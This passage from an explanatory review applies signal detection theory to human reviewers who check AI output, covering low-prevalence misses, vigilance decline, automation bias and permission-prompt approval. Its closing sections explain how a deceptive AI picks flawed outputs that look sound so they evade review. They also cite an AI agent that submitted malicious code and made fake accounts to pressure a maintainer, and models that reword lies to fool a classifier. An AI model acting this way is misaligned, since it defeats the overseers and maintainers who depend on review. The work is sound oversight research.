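| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same, so only the criterion (c) changed. The calculation is less precise than it looks, because each false-alarm rate comes from only about four to seven errors. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best c at a 2% base rate would be about 1.0. Participants used a stricter criterion than that, although they were told it was imperative not to miss a tool.

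People can also miss a rare kind of target when other targets are more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often finds small bugs in an agent's code could miss a kind of flaw that almost never occurs, such as a deleted safety check.

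### Fingerprints and identity cards

The prevalence effect also appears when people compare two images, which takes very little searching. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs of fingerprints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. People made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rare, but only if they learned after each pair whether they had been right. The change was mostly in how readily they called a pair a match, which signal detection theory measures as the criterion, c.

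*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that gave everyone such feedback, compared forensic science trainees with untrained people. When non-matching pairs fell from 50% to 10% of all pairs, the share of them that people wrongly accepted as matches rose from 45% to 70%. If an AI system had again proposed every pair as a match, the overseer's hit rate would fall from 55% to 30% and the false-alarm rate from 29% to 13%. Growns and colleagues count "match" as the "yes" response, so the shift in their average criterion from −0.24 to −0.90 becomes a shift from +0.24 to +0.90 in the overseer's coding. The trainees discriminated slightly better than the untrained people, but rarity affected both groups equally. A method that made people compare the prints region by region did not help either.

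These participants were far less strict than the formula's optimum. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a d′ of about 0.6 with only 10% of pairs non-matching puts the best c above 3, which amounts to accepting every pair. Fleck and Mitroff's participants were stricter than the optimum. The formula predicts which way people's criterion will shift when flaws become rare, but it predicts poorly what criterion they will settle on.

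Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, ran three online experiments with 78, 704 and 1,462 people to test whether professionals resist the effect. Participants compared 100 faces with photographs on identity documents, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents belonged to someone else. The professionals included bar staff, security guards, police officers and border patrol officers who checked identity cards at work.

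When fakes were rare, professionals and lay people became more willing to accept them, and by about the same amount. Bar staff probably see more fake cards than other professionals, but they did no better. In the third experiment, years of experience and days of training did not predict how many fakes a professional accepted. Professionals who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more of the fakes than those who did not. The aids varied widely and nobody used them during the test, so the reason is unclear.

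Discrimination was also somewhat worse with 10% fakes than with 50%, so the criterion may not explain everything. This is hard to judge because of how Weatherford and colleagues corrected extreme scores. With only ten fakes, their correction changed a catch rate of 100% to 80% and a rate of 0% to 20%.

It is mildly encouraging that the professionals, who presumably saw few fakes at work, were no more accepting than lay people in the experiment. They seem to have adjusted their criterion to the documents in front of them. A criterion that adjusts this quickly to rare errors should also adjust when errors become more common.

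### How people learn that errors are rare

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted as much as novices, and time limits made no clear difference. The true average may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported larger effects, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

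Feedback after every item made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. They can also learn this without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but their participants saw a notice of how common tools would be before each set of displays.

Without feedback, rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without sharp boundaries. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had previously left out. Reviewers who judge whether an AI's answer is "misleading" might also widen that category as blatant cases disappear. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has usually weakened the shift towards strictness without reversing it.

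Reviewers of AI output get little feedback, so laboratory studies that give it constantly may overstate the low-prevalence effect among these reviewers. However, the feedback they do get is probably one-sided, because people complain about false alarms sooner than about misses. Truth bias, the tendency to assume statements are honest, could make reviewers even more reluctant to flag problems.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare ones. The bursts also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion for reporting a target would. Planting errors for reviewers to find also raises the base rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence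 effect with probe trials* applies a version of this method to visual search.

### A stricter standard or a shorter look

A reviewer can miss a rare flaw because they see it but decide the evidence is too weak, or because they stop looking before they reach it. Researchers call the cut-off for the first decision the identification threshold and the cut-off for the second the quitting threshold. Rarity could affect either one.

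Wolfe and colleagues first suspected that people quit searching too early, since they responded faster as they got used to finding nothing. Fleck and Mitroff proposed another explanation, that people noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. They let another ten participants reverse their previous answer. At a 2% base rate, these participants missed 27% of tools before their corrections and only 10% after.

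Hasty key presses can't explain the whole effect. According to Growns and colleagues, later attempts to remove it by allowing corrections have largely failed. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their own explanation applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Weatherford and colleagues report that face-matching studies have consistently found no sign of early quitting. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in dynamic search.

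Reviewers have much more opportunity to quit early on a long AI output than on a pair of faces. Someone who expects a 2,000-line code change to be sound may stop after the first few files. The unread files then raise the calculated c, as they did for the reviewer who ran out of time. To tell early quitting from a stricter standard, an organisation would need to record how long reviewers spent on outputs they passed and which files they opened. Changing the payoffs might correct an overly strict standard, but a reviewer who quits early needs to look at more of the output.

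### Decline over a long watch

The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as a session goes on. It can occur while the base rate stays the same, whereas the low-prevalence effect appears when researchers compare streams with different base rates. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watched a clock hand for occasional double steps. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

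Psychologists still disagree about whether d′ falls or c rises over a session. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they discriminated less well. Raja Parasuraman later argued that d′ falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found declines in d′ across a much wider range of tasks.

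Some of those declines may be measurement errors. Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 3 while the criterion c rises from 1 to 1.5 during a session. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. With 100 sound items in each half of the session, the observer may well make no false alarms in either half. The usual correction gives the same false-alarm rate both times, so the calculated d′ falls from about 3.1 to 2.6.

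Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. Someone who stops looking for a while makes no hits and no false alarms, which can look like both a stricter criterion and a lower d′. One reanalysis found evidence of lapses in a large dataset where researchers had previously seen a fall in d′. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported decline in d′. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate alone can't show whether the criterion or d′ has changed.

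These findings may also not carry over to AI output. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over a session when signals stay in view. Code, documents and permission requests normally stay in view, so a decline in detecting errors in them may have another cause.

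One possible explanation is that reviewers gradually learn how rare flaws are. Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that people start a session expecting too many signals, then say "yes" less often until their "yes" responses are about as frequent as the signals. An analysis of 30 studies supported it. If Reviewer A flagged exactly 1% of outputs when 1% were flawed, c would be about 1.6 and the hit rate only 23%. If this theory is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing during the session.

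### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use coding agents may answer dozens of permission requests in one session, nearly all of them harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of how well people make these decisions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

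Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, in which an AI model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

Anthropic published these results to justify an upcoming product change that would make the automated check the default in place of permission prompts. That motive is no reason to reject the numbers, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their d′ and c are unknown.

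A rough estimate is possible because Anthropic also says that ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers had wrongly blocked 3% of safe commands:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −[z(0.136) + z(0.03)] / 2 = −(−1.10 − 1.88) / 2 ≈ 1.5

The two rates come from different people doing different work, and some of the users' rejections were probably correct. The d′ estimate is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and counting the other 7% as false alarms would reduce d′ to about 0.4.

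If d′ was near 0.8, more suspicion alone would not have solved the problem. With c at 0, the testers would have caught about 65% of dangerous commands but also stopped about 35% of safe ones, which few programmers would tolerate. The low d′ probably reflects unread prompts more than a lack of knowledge, since a professional who read a clearly dangerous command should usually have recognised it. Users seem to look harder at other requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although they may dislike a plan without finding an error in it.

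The fall from 17% to 5% is ambiguous in the way Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, but if that rate fell to about 0.5%, d′ didn't change and the testers only became less willing to flag commands. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick approvers from the start.

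The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project, which could have made them careless. But real users also avoid checking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off the permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost anything on the computer. When nearly every prompt is for a harmless action, people have good reason to see the prompts as a burden.

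The automated check may do worse on less obvious dangers. In the earlier Anthropic post, a previous version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### A game full of threats

Players of a browser game, who approved or denied an AI agent's commands under time pressure, did much better than Anthropic's testers. The game's developer analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

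Players missed harmful commands much more often when the danger was less visible. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as opening a file of passwords. The command they missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The game's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

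Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% blocked a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Scalex.dev doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate, so it isn't possible to calculate d′ for the game either.

The two miss rates, about 33% and 86%, can't be compared directly because the tasks differed in so many ways:

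| | Anthropic's testers | Players of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About a third of all commands |
| Warning | None about the prompts | Told to expect threats |
| Main task | Coding | Judging commands |
| After a mistake | Nothing harmful ran | Lost points and a few seconds' delay |
| Kind of danger | Clearly dangerous | From obvious to well hidden |
| Participants | Paid professional testers | Volunteers |

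Some of the game's labels are also debatable. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays a personal settings file, which is harmless unless the file contains passwords.

The difference in base rates alone could produce a gap this large, even if the reviewers were equally skilled. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 34% of cases are threats, Reviewer A's best criterion (c) is about 0.4, which catches 67% of the threats. If 1% of commands were dangerous, the same reviewer's best criterion would catch only 3% of the dangerous ones.

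## How AI advice and AI checking tools move the reviewer

Reviewers also come to expect few errors when they first see the answer of an AI that is usually right. A doctor who reads a scan alone asks what it shows, but one who has already seen the AI's "no tumour" result finds it easier to ask whether there is a reason to object, and to move on if none comes to mind.

The resulting mistakes are called automation bias, but the term covers two different changes in the reviewer. The reviewer may see the evidence as clearly as before but want more of it before contradicting the AI, which raises c. Or the AI's verdict may lead them to look less carefully or to read unclear evidence as supporting it, which makes them worse at telling wrong verdicts from right ones and so lowers d′. In both cases the reviewer starts to make more of the same mistakes as the AI, which makes the review less useful,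 because a second check helps only where the first one failed.

Some deference to the AI is sensible, though. Suppose Reviewer A, with a d′ of 1.68, correctly sorts 80% of scans into normal and abnormal. An AI is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. If accepting a wrong verdict and overruling a right one are equally bad, the best β is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the best c is ln 9 / 1.68, or about 1.3.

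| | A alone | AI alone | A with the AI's verdict, at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Right where the AI is wrong | 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Right where the AI is right | 80% | 100% | 98% |

This is the best A can do, yet A now corrects only 32% of the AI's errors instead of 80%. So a fall in corrections doesn't prove that a reviewer is biased. Whether it shows bias depends on how reliable the AI is and how much its errors matter. If accepting a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as overruling a right one, the best c is close to 0, and A should decide almost as if the AI had given no verdict.

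### Recommendations compared with hypotheses

Benk and Miller studied whether the form of AI help matters. Their participants judged whether a theme was present among 16 words. Some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. Others got "hypothesis-driven" help, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

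Accuracy was similar in every group. The recommendations lowered the threshold for saying "present" (c), while hypothesis-driven help lowered it by only 0.09, too little to distinguish from no effect. Decisions took 48.5 seconds each with hypothesis-driven help, compared with 28.9 with the bare recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that people keep their own standard of evidence when the AI recommends nothing, but the support for this is uneven. Hypothesis-driven help, which makes no recommendation, lowered c, the measure of that standard, by 0.09. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, but with standard errors of about 0.06, the difference could be due to chance. A recommendation with an explanation lowered c by 0.34, which is clearly more than hypothesis-driven help did. Explaining the advice therefore seems to have increased its influence.

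The shift they call a "hidden bias" isn't obviously harmful. Participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (baseline c was about 1.2), and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is bad depends on how often a theme was present and whether missing a theme is worse than reporting one that isn't there.

Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their c was no different. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise does not protect people from the influence of recommendations. Their experts, however, were members of the public who knew more about the task. A better test would measure whether recommendations shifted these people's thresholds less than other people's. Still, the conclusion fits the mammogram experiment, where even very experienced radiologists often gave the wrong rating after wrong advice.

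### Mistakes shared with the model

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far assistance makes people's errors overlap with a model's. The researchers recruited 416 people from the pool of AI-task workers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants answered 3,957 questions from eight datasets. For some datasets, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Other datasets covered facts, reasoning, fairness, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected three answers to each question in each condition and used the most common one.

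Everyone worked either unassisted or with one of two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order, without the model's confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined the answers for the person to review.

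The table compares people's answers with those the same model gave on its own.

| | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
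| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's errors. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, counting a right answer as a hit when the model was wrong and a wrong answer as a false alarm when the model was right. By this measure, both kinds of help made people more reluctant to disagree with the model, and the candidate answers also made them worse at telling when they should. These values are rough, partly because some questions had more than two possible answers, so a person could reject the model's wrong answer and still be wrong. Unassisted people also never saw the model's answer, so when they disagreed with it, they did so unknowingly.

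Reviewing the robot plans comes closest to ordinary oversight. Unassisted people rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when they had candidate answers and 84.9% when they had subtasks. With either kind of help, they got better at approving safe plans. A stricter criterion for objecting would produce both changes.

People often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception questions and 16% in the preferred-reply questions. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so its stated reasons were probably more convincing. The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of them in the cultural knowledge questions.

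In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips. The answer key lists this message as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips. Three unassisted people also answered "not deceptive", with confidence between 50% and 75%. Three others, who read Sonnet's arguments, all answered "deceptive", with confidence between 25% and 50%. They seem to have had doubts but deferred to Sonnet anyway.

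Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't estimate the effect of assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans unassisted, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

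The researchers' software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. Most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions came from this error, which the researchers later corrected.

Differences between the people in each group still probably don't explain the main result. A weaker group should do worse whether the model was right or wrong, but the assisted groups did worse when it was wrong and better when it was right.

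### The same grade under an AI's name

People may treat a mistake differently if they think an AI made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the rest that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

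When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.3 points, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% larger gap. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

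The teachers did not always defer to the AI. They rated it lower than the human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, yet they let more of its harsh grade stand, so a poor opinion of AI does little to prevent deference. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and a school might well pick such teachers to check an AI grader.

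Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was. But the teachers rated the AI after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done.

The label probably changed teachers' readiness to object more than their ability to see the error, since they had a list of the correct answers whoever had proposed the grade. But the experiment included no correctly graded exercises, so it has no false-alarm rate, and neither c nor d′ can be calculated.

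### Critiques and debates as aids

In 2024, many researchers hoped that AI could make its own errors easier to see. A critic model would point out flaws in another model's work. In a *debate*, two copies of a model would argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Both methods were meant to raise d′, since it should be easier to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out than to find it.

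Shi and colleagues describe the early results as mixed. People did better with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that wrote critiques of code, than they did without it, but no better than the model alone. Debate helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) has since tested some simple aids of this kind. In the first experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

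In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then checked it online. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check its claims. The list did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. People who start from an AI's answer may look mostly for evidence that supports it, and find some.

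Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 experiment in which people using a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone, but it involves no checking, and it adds less as the model's knowledge outgrows the person's. The message counts are only suggestive, because hard questions would produce longer conversations under any strategy.

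These experiments used models far weaker than today's, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they did not test longer debates. A stronger model could write better critiques, but it could also argue better for a wrong answer. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for assigned answers to questions on science, logic and probability. The models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. However, each model argued without an opponent who might have exposed the false arguments.

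A conversation with the model also persuaded people more than a bare statement of its answer did. This supports the worry, which Sánchez calls plausible but untested, that fluent and confident language makes automation bias more likely.

AI overseers can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct work. Chen and colleagues had five language models judge restaurant recommendations. When the recommendations came with more detailed records of checking, the models still caught nearly every flaw, but some rejected more correct recommendations. The most affected model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling which restaurant each review described reduced the problem. The two most advanced models hardly changed. The experiment included no human overseers.

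### Judging before seeing the advice

A popular remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own verdict before they see the AI's. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and it should stop the AI's answer from influencing a reviewer's first look at the evidence. Schlicker and colleagues tested it in their trial with heart recordings. Half of the 48 physicians saw the AI's label before they listened. The others classified the recording first, then saw the label and could revise their answer. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

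Judging before seeing the AI label did not help overall. In the last block, where every AI label was wrong, physicians who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance, but a large benefit from judging first is very unlikely in that block.

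The physicians' first answers, made without the AI, did not become less accurate across the four blocks. From the second block on, physicians' accuracy with the AI was lower than their unaided accuracy, though higher than the AI's own. Physicians who judged first must therefore have given up some correct answers.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because the physicians blamed themselves for the disagreements. The physicians' confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. A physician who has read that the AI is 96% accurate, and who doesn't learn the right answers, has some reason to assume the mistake is their own.

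The trial has limits. The AI's reliability fell in the same order for every participant, and in the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings, so the wrong labels were not the only change. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. A milder or more erratic malfunction might affect people differently.

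Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn which AI advisers to trust. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and updated their answers. Some advisers had argued for the correct answer in every earlier conversation, and others for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, consistently right advisers persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the right advisers and 48% for the wrong ones, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

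All participants in these experiments answered on their own before seeing the advice, and that alone did not teach them to distrust a bad adviser. They also needed to find out whether they or the adviser had been right, and people who check AI output seldom find that out soon enough.

### Combining separate judgments

Another approach never shows people the AI's verdict. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree," in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

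Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with their ten existing datasets, combining the judgments of people who had worked without AI. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.5 points when they pooled the data. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It requires a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

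However, the procedure is worse than people given advice at catching the AI's errors. It was 12 points less accurate than they were when the AI was wrong, though 10 points more accurate when the AI was right.

The design explains much of this, because the AI's answer falls only if two people reject it. Suppose each person is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, independently of the other person and the AI. The procedure then overrules a share p² of the AI's wrong answers and (1 − p)² of its right ones. For p = 0.7:

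| | Wrong AI answers overruled (H) | Right AI answers overruled (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's unaided judgment | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 49% | 9% | 1.32 | 0.68 |

Combining two people's judgments raises d′, but the combination rule also sets a strict criterion. In the real data, people's errors were also not independent of the AI's. When the first person had correctly disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected that answer only 47% of the time.

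The AI was right in 77% of cases, so per 100 cases the procedure gains about 8 correct answers where the AI is right and loses about 3 where it is wrong. That is better overall if all mistakes are equally bad, but worse if accepting an AI's error is more than about three times as bad as overruling a correct answer, as is usually true when overseeing dangerous actions.

Shi and colleagues tried to replace the second person with software that chose between the human and the AI answer to each question. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. Switching to the unassisted human answer whenever only that answer was right would have raised this to 78.0%. Pairing either model with people also worked better than pairing the two models with each other, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions.

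But the software did not choose well between the answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. The confidence measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the human judges.

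A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In 39 cases, Sonnet approved an unsafe robot plan in all five attempts while the human majority correctly rejected it. A rule that keeps the model's answer when it is consistent would keep the wrong answer in all of these cases. In the datasets about unsafe plans, deceptive messages and sabotage, about 59% of the useful human corrections were missed by all three selection methods that Shi and colleagues compared. In the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% were.

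## Why deliberate deception is harder to catch than error

If software can't reliably flag the cases of deception and sabotage that need human judgment, people have to find those cases themselves, and the outputs may have been shaped to escape their notice.

### How deception lowers d′

Honest errors vary widely in how suspicious they look. An AI that misreads a question may give an absurd answer or a believable one, because it isn't choosing its errors to be believable. A deceptive AI picks the flawed output that looks most like a sound one. This brings the distributions of suspicion for flawed and sound outputs closer together, which lowers d′.

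Suppose a reviewer normally flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, and deception makes the flawed outputs look one standard deviation less suspicious. If the reviewer keeps the same cut-off, they still flag 20% of sound outputs but only 44% of flawed ones, and d′ falls from 1.68 to 0.68. To catch 80% of flawed outputs again, they would have to flag 56% of sound ones.

The calculated c also rises, from 0 to 0.5, although A is no more trusting than before. It rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which has moved. A high c on deceptive material is therefore weak evidence that reviewers trusted the deceiver.

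The same shift can occur without anyone intending it. Suppose a training process rewards a model whenever a rater approves its answer, and the rater catches 60 of every 100 wrong answers. Training steers the model away from those 60 because they go unrewarded. The errors disappear if the model can learn the right answers, but otherwise it can still win approval with wrong answers like the 40 the rater missed. Such answers count as deception under the definition in the first section, because they create a false belief and serve to win approval.

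Language models can already make lies look more like truths to an automated classifier. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, started with lies that a classifier had confidently caught. The classifier then missed 90.6% of the lies that a language model reworded, compared with 52.7% of those that people reworded. Human readers might react differently.

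A deceiver can also pressure the reviewer. In July 2026, an AI agent in a UK AI Security Institute test submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have studied human lies for much longer than AI deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged on the spot, without training or special aids, whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

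If we count a lie as a flawed output and calling it a lie as a flag, people flagged 47% of lies (H) and 39% of truths (F). The average d′ was 0.24, about half that of the untrained people who compared fingerprints. The criterion c was about 0.18, which indicates a mild reluctance to flag, known as the *truth bias*.

In studies where people caught more lies, they usually also disbelieved more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious people were and much less in how well they distinguished lies from truths. The highest group average for accuracy in any study was 73%, and Bond and DePaulo attribute such occasional high scores to chance.

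Professional experience made little difference. The reports included 2,842 police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose jobs expose them to lies. In 20 direct comparisons, they distinguished lies from truths no better than other people. Across all the studies, they believed slightly fewer statements than non-experts (52% versus 56%), which would be a change in response bias (c), but the direct comparisons did not clearly show this difference.

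Accuracy may be this low because people look for the wrong signs or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations. According to Pfründer and colleagues, it mainly supported the second, finding that people rely largely on valid signs but that those signs are weak. If so, teaching people what to look for can't raise d′ very far.

AI judges have done no better on similar material. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge 700 statements, and the models were right about 54.5% of the time. Giving them academic work on a theory of deception hardly changed their accuracy, but the share of statements they judged true ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory.

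The 54% figure applies to people who can judge a statement only by how it sounds or looks. Bond and DePaulo point out that people outside the laboratory usually discover a lie days or months later, through physical evidence or another person. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people detect lies much better when they can check facts and know the context. An overseer who runs the code or opens the cited document can check facts, while one who reads only the agent's summary is closer to the laboratory participants. The agent's lack of a face or voice should matter less, since people who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speaker.

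Having seen a speaker before helps people detect deception slightly. In experiments that made the comparison, people were right 55.9% of the time about speakers they had already seen and 52.3% of the time about speakers they had not. But across all the studies, people were more likely to believe a speaker they had seen before. A reviewer who has worked with the same agent for months may learn what its normal work looks like, but may also become more willing to accept that work.

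### Accuracy depends on how many lies there are

Because these judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on the mixture they receive. The *Park–Levine model*, named after the communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, is the accuracy formula from the first section applied to lies. If a share b of the statements are lies, then with the averages above:

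accuracy = b × 47% + (1 − b) × 61%

Accuracy falls linearly as the share of lies rises, from 61% when everyone is honest to 47% when everyone lies. The table also includes a hypothetical suspicious judge with the same d′ but a c of −0.18 instead of +0.18, who recognises 61% of lies and 47% of truths.

| Share of lies | Average judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% |
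| 90% | 48.4% | 59.6% |

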